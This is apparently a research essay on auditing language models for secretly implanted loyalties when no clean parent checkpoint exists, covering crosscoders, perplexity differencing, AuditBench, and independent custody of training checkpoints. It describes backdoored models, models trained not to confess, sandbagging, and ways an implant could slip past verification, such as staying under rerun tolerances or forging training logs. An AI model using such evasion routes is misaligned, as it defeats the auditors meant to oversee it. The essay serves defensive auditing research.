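An auditor may lack a trusted reference for three reasons. The developer may have the suspect model's parent but refuse to share it. The parent may be available but already have the preference. Or there may be no usable parent, because nobody kept one or because the only checkpoints that predate the preference contain no information about the entity.

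An untrusted parent is still worth comparing with the suspect, since the difference shows what later training did. The auditor can also run any single-model test on both. If both models favor a bank over its rivals by the same margin, the preference probably predates the parent, and the auditor should look at earlier training. If the developer withholds the parent or nobody kept it, the auditor needs another baseline, such as another company's model or the suspect's own treatment of similar names.

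### Another developer's model as the reference

An auditor can't subtract one model's activations from those of an unrelated model, but can still train a crosscoder on both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken used one to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but the two models divide text into tokens differently. One tokenizer might keep "1989" whole while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program compares the two token sequences from the start. When the next tokens don't match, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until both sides spell the same text. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each side, here "1989" and "9", because by then each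 model has processed the whole piece. This worked on 992 of 1,000 sample texts, and most failures involved unusual characters such as curly quotation marks. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on 100 million of these pairs, half from web text and half from chats.

An ordinary crosscoder favours shared latents, and even its most lopsided latents keep some connection to both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore decided in advance which latents would be exclusive. Of 131,072 latents, they reserved 5% for Llama (the set $I_L$), 5% for Qwen ($I_Q$) and left the rest shared ($I_S$). Leaving out constants, the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations as

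$$\hat h^L = \sum_{j \in I_L \cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^L, \qquad \hat h^Q = \sum_{j \in I_Q \cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^Q.$$

A latent in $I_Q$ can't be used to reconstruct Llama's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On simulated data with known answers, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders, but it usually also produced more false ones.

Qwen had an exclusive latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the latent produced something like propaganda, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer. Qwen also had separate latents for China's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism, and steering towards it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.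 When the researchers steered along these latents and asked about other countries, the models still brought up China's ruling party or the United States, so the latents concern particular states rather than propaganda or patriotism in general.

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models, had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtracted the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. All of these political latents scored 5, the maximum.

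The party latent appeared in all five crosscoders trained with different settings or random seeds. The American latent appeared in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a party latent also appeared in the DeepSeek model. That is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek built this model on a version of Qwen3 8B.

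Jiralerspong and Bricken also expected to find the political latents, based on earlier work. They picked out potentially concerning latents by their automatic descriptions and then tested those by steering. Most of the exclusive latents showed no meaningful difference in behaviour. The method can find unexpected mechanisms, and it found one that makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text. But an auditor looking for an unknown principal would have to sort through about 6,500 exclusive latents for the suspect model alone, and a rarely mentioned person might not have a latent.

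### Why a difference between developers isn't an implant

Llama and Qwen differ in their training text, and their developers have different policies and work under different laws. Qwen's party latent could come from a deliberate decision to follow Chinese rules, from the state media in Chinese web text, or from both. Llama's American latent could come from American web text without anyone at Meta intending it. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the latents came from.

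"Exclusive" means only that one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other. The other model may still handle the concept well. The label also depends on the choice of reference. A latent that is exclusive to Qwen when the reference is Llama might be shared if the reference came from another Chinese company.

An auditor with a clean parent can at least say that a change happened during a known stage of training. Comparing the suspect with another company's model shows only that the two differ, and either could be the unusual one. If the suspect recommends an airline more often than the reference does, the suspect may favour the airline, or the reference may have learned to avoid it. A third company's model can help to settle this if it behaves like one of the two.

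### Comparing text probabilities

Perplexity differencing, a method from 2026, compares two models' outputs and accepts almost any second model as the reference. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a text $x$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}_M(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_M(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from web pages, code or other general text and has the suspect continue each one for up to 100 tokens. The openings can stand alone or begin the suspect's answer to the request "Tell me anything". The auditor then sorts the results by

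$$\text{PPL}_R(x) - \text{PPL}_S(x),$$

which puts text that the suspect finds natural and the reference finds strange at the top. This requires token probabilities from both models but no access to their weights or activations. An unrelated reference can work because text that reflects an unusual piece of training will be unlikely under almost any model that didn't have that training.

Tests of the method covered 76 model organisms with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion weights. For most of them, text near the top of the list revealed what the fine-tuning had taught. The parent was the best reference, but models from other families exposed the behaviours nearly as often. On AuditBench, an automated investigator that could read the top-ranked texts identified the hidden behaviour in 73% of runs on average, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in the original tests by Sheshadri and colleagues.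 Most of the improvement remained when the reference was OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which isn't related to the AuditBench models.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a carefully hidden loyalty. The method depends on leakage, where a model's trained behaviour appears in unrelated text. Its developers conclude that many public model organisms are poor stand-ins for models whose behaviour is really hidden. The method gave no clear signal for a model that assumes its user is a woman, and only one ambiguous clue for a model with a preference for cats. A loyalty that appears only when a user meets a particular condition might not leak at all.

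Reversing the roles may help find preferences that work by omission. The reference generates the texts, and the auditor looks for those to which the suspect assigns low probability. In a test on the AuditBench model that favours Russia, with its parent as the reference, several of the top texts mentioned the United States. This is only weak evidence of the preference, but a search for words the suspect uses more often would miss it.

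Perplexities from unrelated models may not be directly comparable either, because the models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If two models give a sentence the same log-probability of −30, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their perplexities are $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$ and $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares models' perplexities to detect invented facts, says differences in architecture and training data also make the scales differ. It rescales each model's scores using text on which the models should agree. An auditor could do the same with ordinary web text. Even then, harmless code may fill the top of the list if the reference is bad at writing code.

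If the developer provides only the suspect model's finished answers, the auditor can still have a language model describe how they differ from those of another company's model. Kempf and colleagues used a language model in this way to compare two releases of Gemini.

Another possible substitute for the parent is a model with a suitable prompt. According to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adversarial decoding can also work with a safety-prompted reference. This could reveal harmful behaviour that a safety prompt suppresses, but a mild preference for one bank may not conflict with the prompt, and then both models would show it.

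### Would two companies' models share a loyalty?

Another company's model is a useful reference only if it doesn't have the same implant. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that it usually won't have it, because someone has to succeed in installing a secret loyalty, and one principal is unlikely to install one at every leading company. The post suggests that a government worried about one company's model could have models from several companies check each other's work. According to the post, accidental misalignment might instead affect every company's models at once, because the companies all face the same technical problem.

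The post gives two exceptions. One actor might compromise every leading company, or one company might get so far ahead that no other model is good enough to check its work. The author thinks the second is more likely than not, and concludes that checking models against each other is worth doing but probably not enough.

Another objection is that an attacker may not have to infiltrate every company to affect their models. Developers train on much of the same web text, so planted documents could reach several models. Some developers train on other models' answers, and Draganov and colleagues showed that a preference for a politician can pass between model families in this way. Companies may also buy training examples from the same contractor. A commenter on *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* similarly argued that comparing a model with several references won't reveal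 a behaviour that comes from a shared base model or is common across the industry, because every reference has it.

A shared supplier can make it much more likely that several models have the same loyalty. As an invented example, suppose a principal has a 1% chance of compromising each of three companies, independently. The chance that all three models share the loyalty is then one in a million. If the companies also use the same data contractor, and the principal has a 0.5% chance of compromising that contractor and reaching all three models, the chance rises to at least one in 200, about 5,000 times higher.

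The argument from independence is therefore strongest for an attack on a company's own systems, such as an employee adding examples to a private dataset, and much weaker for an attack through web text. An auditor should choose references from developers with different data sources and suppliers, and avoid any model trained on outputs from the suspect model or its teacher model.

### Comparing names within one model

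An auditor who has only the suspect model can still compare how it treats a name with how it treats that name's peers, but the resulting score will include preferences the model learned for ordinary reasons.

Lamerton and Roger tried this on their 7-billion-weight model, which is loyal to one politician. They repeated their most informed audit, in which the auditor knows both the principal and the activating condition, substituting each of four other politicians for the principal. With their fixed set of prompting techniques, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. In conversations run by the automated auditor Petri, the real principal stood out on three of four measures. But when the auditor knew the name but not the condition, Petri's results showed no meaningful difference between the politicians.

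The rates of 4% to 8% show why the other names are necessary. An auditor who tested only one of those four politicians would have seen some loyal-looking behaviour and might have named the wrong person. Swapping names should also help with models that go along with almost any extreme request, because they would treat all the politicians alike.

A loyalty that spreads to the peers is harder to detect, as it is in comparisons between checkpoints. Lamerton and Roger trained another version of the model without examples of it refusing to help other politicians. This version showed loyal behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those politically similar to the principal.

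Ordinary opinions are a bigger problem. A model may rate one airline far below its rivals because the airline has a poor safety record. Other companies' models will probably know about that record too, so comparing with them removes some of the effect. Suppose that an innocent entity's gap from its peers is the sum of two parts. One part reflects what every model has learned about the entity and has a standard deviation of $c$. The other is particular to each model and has a standard deviation of $s$. The gap in the suspect alone then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c^2 + s^2}$. Subtracting the average gap in $k$ other companies' models removes the common part and leaves

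$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}.$$

The table uses invented values of $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, and the threshold of 3.5 standard deviations for 200 candidates. The last row uses the standard deviation of 0.04 from the earlier example with a clean checkpoint. The last column shows how far the preference would have to move a choice that would otherwise be 50–50.

| What the auditor compares with | Standard deviation | Gap needed | Chance of favourable answer |
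|---|---|---|---|
| Peers in the suspect only | 0.54 | 1.88 | 87% |
| One other company's model | 0.28 | 0.99 | 73% |
| Five other companies' models | 0.22 | 0.77 | 68% |
| A clean earlier checkpoint | 0.04 | 0.14 | 53% |

Real values could be quite different, but adding more companies' models can never bring the standard deviation below $s$, because the suspect's own peculiarities remain. Only a closely related model shares most of those peculiarities. Without such a model, an auditor can realistically look for strong favouritism but not for a slight lean.

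### Searching one model without a list of names

An auditor who trains a sparse autoencoder on the suspect model needs neither a second model nor a list of names. The best-known attempt to use one in an audit is the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in March 2025. Four teams with different levels of access investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models used in training by exploiting their biases. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger note that sparse autoencoders could recover it, while direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions. Kocher and colleagues, who also discuss a later game of the same kind, add that some teams failed even after tens of hours.

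The game shows that people can find a hidden objective without comparing checkpoints, but that objective affected many kinds of answers, from recipes to code. Loyalty to one politician would give a team far fewer chances to notice something odd. Auditors did much worse in a later game, where they had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on which tests. According to Kocher and colleagues, they classified only one of the five correctly.

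AuditBench used an automated investigator in place of the human teams, and sparse autoencoders gave it little benefit overall. The tool ran 50 general prompts through the suspect model and listed the most active latents at each token, leaving out tokens where those latents had no common theme. For one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, this raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because latents about governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Another model had a hidden habit of cheating on coding tests. Its latents referred to competitive programming, a closely related topic, but the investigator asked generic questions and missed the habit.

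These tests used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire released for Llama 3.3 70B, the parent of the AuditBench models. An auditor without access to a suspect model's parent would probably have to train a new autoencoder.

Only two of AuditBench's 14 behaviours clearly favour a named party: the preference for Russia's interests and the positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues used models with the Russian preference while developing their tools, so results on it may be too optimistic. None of the white-box tools helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a name to test, and the investigator then confirmed the preference by comparing how the model treated people from different companies.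 With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

As with rank truncation, success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of AuditBench models, which had learned from documents about their behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger form of training against confession. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

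Later methods have improved on these results but haven't solved the problem. *WaXup* (2026) trains a model to report what behaviour a fine-tuned model has learned, using 520 fine-tuned models whose behaviours are known. It creates extra training examples by averaging the weights of some of these models. For AuditBench models trained on conversations, this raised the rate of correct reports by 5.1 or 7.3 percentage points, depending on how the models had been trained not to confess. These were relative gains of 28% and 44%, which imply final rates of only about 23% and 24%.

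### Testing how easily a model learns a preference

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* takes another approach. The auditor trains the suspect on blatant examples of a behaviour but lets only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it openly more easily than a model that doesn't. If $e_p$ is the strength of the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of the weights, the measure is

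$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_1},$$

where $e_1$ is the strength after training all of them. Training too few weights teaches the model nothing, and training too many teaches the behaviour to any model.

The auditor can compare the suspect model with other companies' models or compare several behaviours in the suspect alone. One test compared behaviours in a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which already claimed to have run code that it hadn't. With 5% of the weights trained, that behaviour scored 0.64. Lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search hadn't found in the model, both scored 0.00.

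An auditor could adapt this to entities by writing one set of examples that favours an airline and then swapping in the names of its rivals. If the suspect learned to favour the first airline far more easily than the others, the auditor would have a reason to investigate. Nobody seems to have tried this on a secret loyalty, and the Russian-loyalty model wasn't among the seven AuditBench models in the study. A model might also learn to favour famous companies more easily than obscure ones, so the choice of rivals would matter as much as it does for choice margins.

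### What each option assumes

Every option needs something to be clean, even if it isn't an earlier checkpoint.

| Option | What must be free of the preference | Could it identify a named principal? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-architecture crosscoder | The other company's model | Yes, if the principal has its own latent |
| Perplexity differencing | The other model | Yes, if the name leaks into unrelated text |
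| Name-by-name test across companies | Most of the other models | Only if the name is on the list |
| Name-by-name test in the suspect | The suspect's treatment of the peers | Only if the name is on the list |
| Sparse autoencoder on the suspect | Nothing, but someone must recognise what is abnormal | Sometimes, though often only a topic |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The comparison models, behaviours or names | Only if the auditor already suspects it |
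| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The model trained to imitate the suspect | No, it finds unusual prompts |

The last row is the method Haselhorst and colleagues used to rank groups of prompts. With it they found, without reading the model's answers, that a deliberately underperforming model reacted unusually to multiple-choice questions. They explain that the signal comes mainly from the model detecting whether a trigger is present, rather than from the behaviour that follows. For a secret loyalty, the method might therefore point to questions about federal policy without showing whose interests the answers serve.

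An auditor with no candidate names could start with perplexity differencing, then use new prompts to compare how the model treats any names that turn up with how it treats their peers. Both steps could miss a loyalty that appears only under a rare condition, because the name might not leak into unrelated text and the model might treat it normally in the new prompts.

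## Could independent custody of training checkpoints supply the reference?

During training, a developer could deposit checkpoints with an independent custodian, so that an auditor could later compare any two stages without relying on a copy the developer chooses. If the files are too sensitive to share, the developer could keep them and deposit only their cryptographic fingerprints. Either way, the deposits have to begin before anyone suspects an implant, because the developer may have deleted earlier checkpoints by then.

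### What others have proposed

The closest precedent is *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data. To check that a developer had used only the trust's data, the trust would request an encrypted series of checkpoints, a list of the data used to reach each one, and other information such as the optimiser state (numbers the training program keeps for each weight between steps). It would then rerun parts of the training. These checks were meant to police data use, not to find hidden preferences.

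Concern about secret loyalties has led to ideas for keeping detailed records of training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discuss storing a snapshot at every training step, with the weights, optimiser state, random seeds and data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way. Both treat these records as part of the developer's own security. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes a commercial service that deposits model weights and training data with a neutral third party, but the service is meant to protect customers whose supplier fails.

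Nobody seems to have published a plan for a custodian to keep checkpoints so that auditors can search them for implanted preferences. The timing, contents and safeguards of such a scheme have to be inferred from these precedents and from what the comparisons require.

### When to deposit, and what

The developer should deposit a checkpoint before and after every change of training data or method. For a typical model, that means depositing the random starting weights, several checkpoints from pretraining, and one from the end of each post-training stage. The record then covers all training after the first deposit, although longer gaps between deposits make a faint preference harder to find.

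Each deposit should also happen as soon as the checkpoint exists, so that the developer can't pick a misleading reference later.

An auditor needs only the weights to compare two models, but rerunning the training between them also requires the optimiser state, the code, the random seeds and the data in its original order. The record should include any model that judged answers during preference optimisation, as well as the answers the suspect model generated during reinforcement learning and the scores they received. Otherwise an auditor could miss a preference passed on by a biased judge, because the listed prompts may look harmless.

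### The storage sum

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) if each weight is a 16-bit number, or two bytes. A common optimiser, Adam, keeps three 32-bit numbers for each weight: a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. These add 12 bytes per weight, so a full deposit is

$$10^{12} \times (2 + 12)\ \text{bytes} = 14\ \text{TB}.$$

The table assumes a run of 100,000 steps and a storage price of $100 per terabyte per year. That price roughly matches the estimate in *Proof of retention* that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year.

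| Schedule | Deposits | Weights only | With optimiser state | Yearly cost of full deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage boundaries | 10 | 20 TB | 140 TB | $14,000 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 100 | 200 TB | 1,400 TB | $140,000 |
| Every step | 100,000 | 200,000 TB | 1.4 million TB | $140 million |

Ten or even a hundred deposits would cost very little compared with training a model of this size. A deposit at every step would be a serious expense, and Banerjee and Aarne expect major storage bottlenecks. Developers often start a new stage with a fresh optimiser state, so many deposits at stage boundaries could contain only the weights. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 fingerprints would take up only 3.2 megabytes.

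### How a custodian could check a deposit

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same number. If a developer publishes a checkpoint's hash in March, an auditor can tell in December whether the file has changed. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one, called the root. The developer can publish just the root and later reveal a single checkpoint, with proof that it was in the original set.

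A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was ever a real checkpoint. *Proof of retention* points out that a company could register a file of zeros and keep it unchanged. The custodian could rule this out by running the model and checking that it predicts text about as well as a model at that stage should. The custodian should also compare the hash of the last deposit with that of the deployed weights. A working model could still have had undeclared training.

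A stronger check is to rerun part of the training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, divide a run into short segments and have the trainer commit to the checkpoints at the end of each epoch, or pass through the data. The verifier then picks segments at random, using random numbers that didn't exist when the trainer made the commitment. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the committed weights at the start and end of a segment, and $\hat\theta_b$ is where the rerun ends, the mismatch is

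$$r = \frac{\|\hat\theta_b - \theta_b\|}{\|\theta_b - \theta_a\|}.$$

Some mismatch is normal, because reruns on different hardware differ slightly even when no one cheats. The verifier therefore sets a tolerance by rerunning segments of their own training.

If a share $s$ of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

$$1 - (1 - s)^k.$$

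If 10% of the segments are fabricated, a custodian who reruns 50 segments has a 99.5% chance of catching the trainer. An entity implant is much harder to catch because it could take only a few hundred examples. If someone adds them in one segment out of 1,000, rerunning 50 segments has only a 5% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the custodian would have to rerun 950 segments, which takes nearly as much compute as the original training.

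Model comparison could help the custodian choose which parts of training to check. If the model's choice margin for one bank jumps between two deposited checkpoints while the margins for its peers don't, the custodian can rerun that full training interval on the declared data to see whether something undeclared caused the jump.

An attacker could also exploit the tolerance. Suppose the custodian accepts any mismatch up to 5% of the distance that the weights moved in a segment. An attacker could then push the weights towards a preference by slightly less than 5% in every segment. Over 100 segments of similar length, random errors of 5% would partly cancel and add up to about half of one segment's movement, but pushes in the same direction would add up to nearly five times one segment's movement. The custodian should therefore also average the mismatches over many segments. Any consistent mismatch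 that remains would be a good candidate for a token readout, because the rerun has already accounted for the declared training.

### Proofs of training and their weaknesses

Schemes of this kind began as a way to show that someone had done the training they claimed. In proof of learning, the trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns part of the logged training. Nguyen and colleagues cite later work showing that an attacker can construct logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training takes.

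The most worrying version of this attack for custody would be an invented clean training history that leads to a tampered model. Requiring the developer to publish each checkpoint's fingerprint during training makes this harder, because the fingerprints must be published before the final weights exist. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer publishes the fingerprints only after training. This prevents the trainer from changing the checkpoints once the auditors have chosen which intervals to open, but the trainer still has the whole training period to prepare a false record.

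*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the broader idea of a proof of training data, which is meant to convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. One method has the trainer commit to a random seed in advance. Another checks whether a checkpoint predicts its most recent training examples unusually well, as it should because models temporarily overfit to data they have just trained on. The paper's procedures caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

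However, evidence that a model was trained on the declared data doesn't show that it was trained on nothing else. Liu and Sharma criticise overfitting-based methods for this reason in *Training Witnesses* (2026) and report that they have low detection rates for added data. That is a serious weakness here, because an insider might try to implant a preference by adding data, such as 500 examples favouring an airline.

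Liu and Sharma's alternative records a compact summary of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of updates. A verifier can also ask whether the training included a particular text. But the verifier needs the full initial state of the run, and the practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter the disguised program that signs the record. The largest model Liu and Sharma tested had 2 billion weights, and the method increased its training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A trillion-weight model would be about 500 times larger. SciCheck's evidence comes from much smaller networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

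A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs, so it could in principle remove the need to show anyone the checkpoints. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' requests for calculations on them. An auditor might use this to obtain a bank's choice margin at two checkpoints without seeing either. These proofs may be too slow, though. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a trillion-weight model could take about 28 hours.

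Hardware differences also complicate disputes. In *Verde* (2025), two trainers run the same job and send a referee hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs and asks for more closely spaced checkpoints just before it, repeating this until only one step remains. This works only if honest runs match exactly, since a single rounding difference changes the hash. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* addresses this problem so that an auditor can find where two runs diverged and a client can challenge an auditor who may be corrupt. Banerjee and Aarne also call for more research on repeatable training, because auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

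### Theft, secrecy and who holds the keys

Every deposit creates another copy that someone could steal. A stolen base-model checkpoint could be more dangerous than the released assistant, because it hasn't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. A custodian that held deposits from several companies would be an especially attractive target.

One remedy is to encrypt the deposits and split the key among several parties. Suppose five parties hold shares of the key and any three can open a deposit. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, a thief has about a 0.12% chance of obtaining three shares, compared with 5% if one custodian held the whole key. Requiring all five shares would make theft almost impossible, but if each party also had a 5% chance of losing its share, there would be a 23% chance of the auditor being locked out. Splitting the key helps much less if one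 government or company can pressure several of the holders.

*Proof of retention* describes a fingerprint-only scheme as safer than escrow because it avoids the extra copies. The developer keeps each file and regularly proves that it still has it. In a simple version, the custodian asks for randomly chosen blocks of the file and checks them against the fingerprint. If the developer had lost 1% of the blocks, a request for 500 would reveal this 99.3% of the time. The developer could still destroy the file before an audit or refuse to open it, which would give the auditor good reason to be suspicious but no reference to compare the model with.

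Published hashes work well with audits on the developer's premises. The auditor checks the stored checkpoints against the hashes, runs the comparison there and leaves with only the results. The auditor has to control the computer used for both steps, since one controlled by the developer could report false results.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than the weights, because a complete record of the data and code is close to a recipe for the model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicts that commercial concerns will make developers hesitant. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) offers a compromise in which the verifier picks a few transitions between checkpoints and the developer discloses only the data for those. But checking fewer transitions makes a short, undeclared round of training easier to miss.

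If the fingerprints were public, a captured custodian couldn't change a deposit unnoticed, but it could still leak the files, deny auditors access, or let the principal study the references and prepare a model that evades the comparison. Keeping copies with custodians in different countries would reduce the risk of losing access but create more places from which someone could steal the files.

Government custody has another problem when the government may be the principal. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that the US executive branch has good reason to look for loyalties to companies or foreign states, but not for loyalties to its own officials. The executive branch also has power over developers through contracts, export licences and antitrust cases. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress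 to set up an independent technical team outside the executive branch. That team could hold one share of a split key, but it shouldn't be able to open deposits alone, because members of Congress could also want a model to favour them.

The developer's leaders can be a threat too. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives often have the authority to override security controls. An executive who wanted a loyal model could order staff to register a false checkpoint, so someone outside the company has to check each deposit when the company makes it.

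### The position in December 2026

The best precedents for independent custody are open models. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model and published the order of the training data, and the Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo with intermediate checkpoints, data and code. Anyone can compare two stages of these models or rerun the training between them. Researchers could also use them to test custody cheaply, by implanting a preference after one checkpoint is deposited and before the next, then asking an independent team to find it. These projects don't show whether a company would let outsiders keep checkpoints of a model whose weights are secret.

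Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to let outside auditors examine their safety controls when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

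*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor Stan's list of deadlines mentions keeping or sharing intermediate checkpoints. The January standards could still cover this, since an auditor can hardly assess how a company monitored a model during training without some record of that training. The accord also doesn't remove the conflict of interest that worries Dillingham and colleagues, because the task force that agreed the dates is part of the executive branch and the director of national intelligence chairs it.

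Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, according to *Proof of retention*. That would preserve each finished model, but not necessarily the checkpoints from before and after each training stage. A later model also may not have been trained from an earlier release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training process and data, but an auditor would need the earlier checkpoint's weights to make the comparison.

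### What custody can't fix

Even with perfect custody, every deposited checkpoint may have the preference if the training data was corrupted before the first deposit. Depositing the random starting weights as well wouldn't help much, because they contain no knowledge of the person, company or state.

Models that already exist have the same problem. If a developer joins a custody scheme in 2027 and continues training a 2026 base model that already has an implanted preference, the first checkpoint it deposits would contain that preference. A new model could also acquire one from an older model that wrote its training data or judged its answers, unless the older model's history is in custody too.

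The deposited data record would still help if someone later exposed a poisoned source. Suppose a contractor admits in 2028 to having planted training examples that favor a bank. An auditor could search the records for those examples and find every model and training stage that used them. The reference would then be the last checkpoint saved before training on them began. Without that admission, the custodian could show exactly which data produced the model but not whether anyone had tampered with the data.
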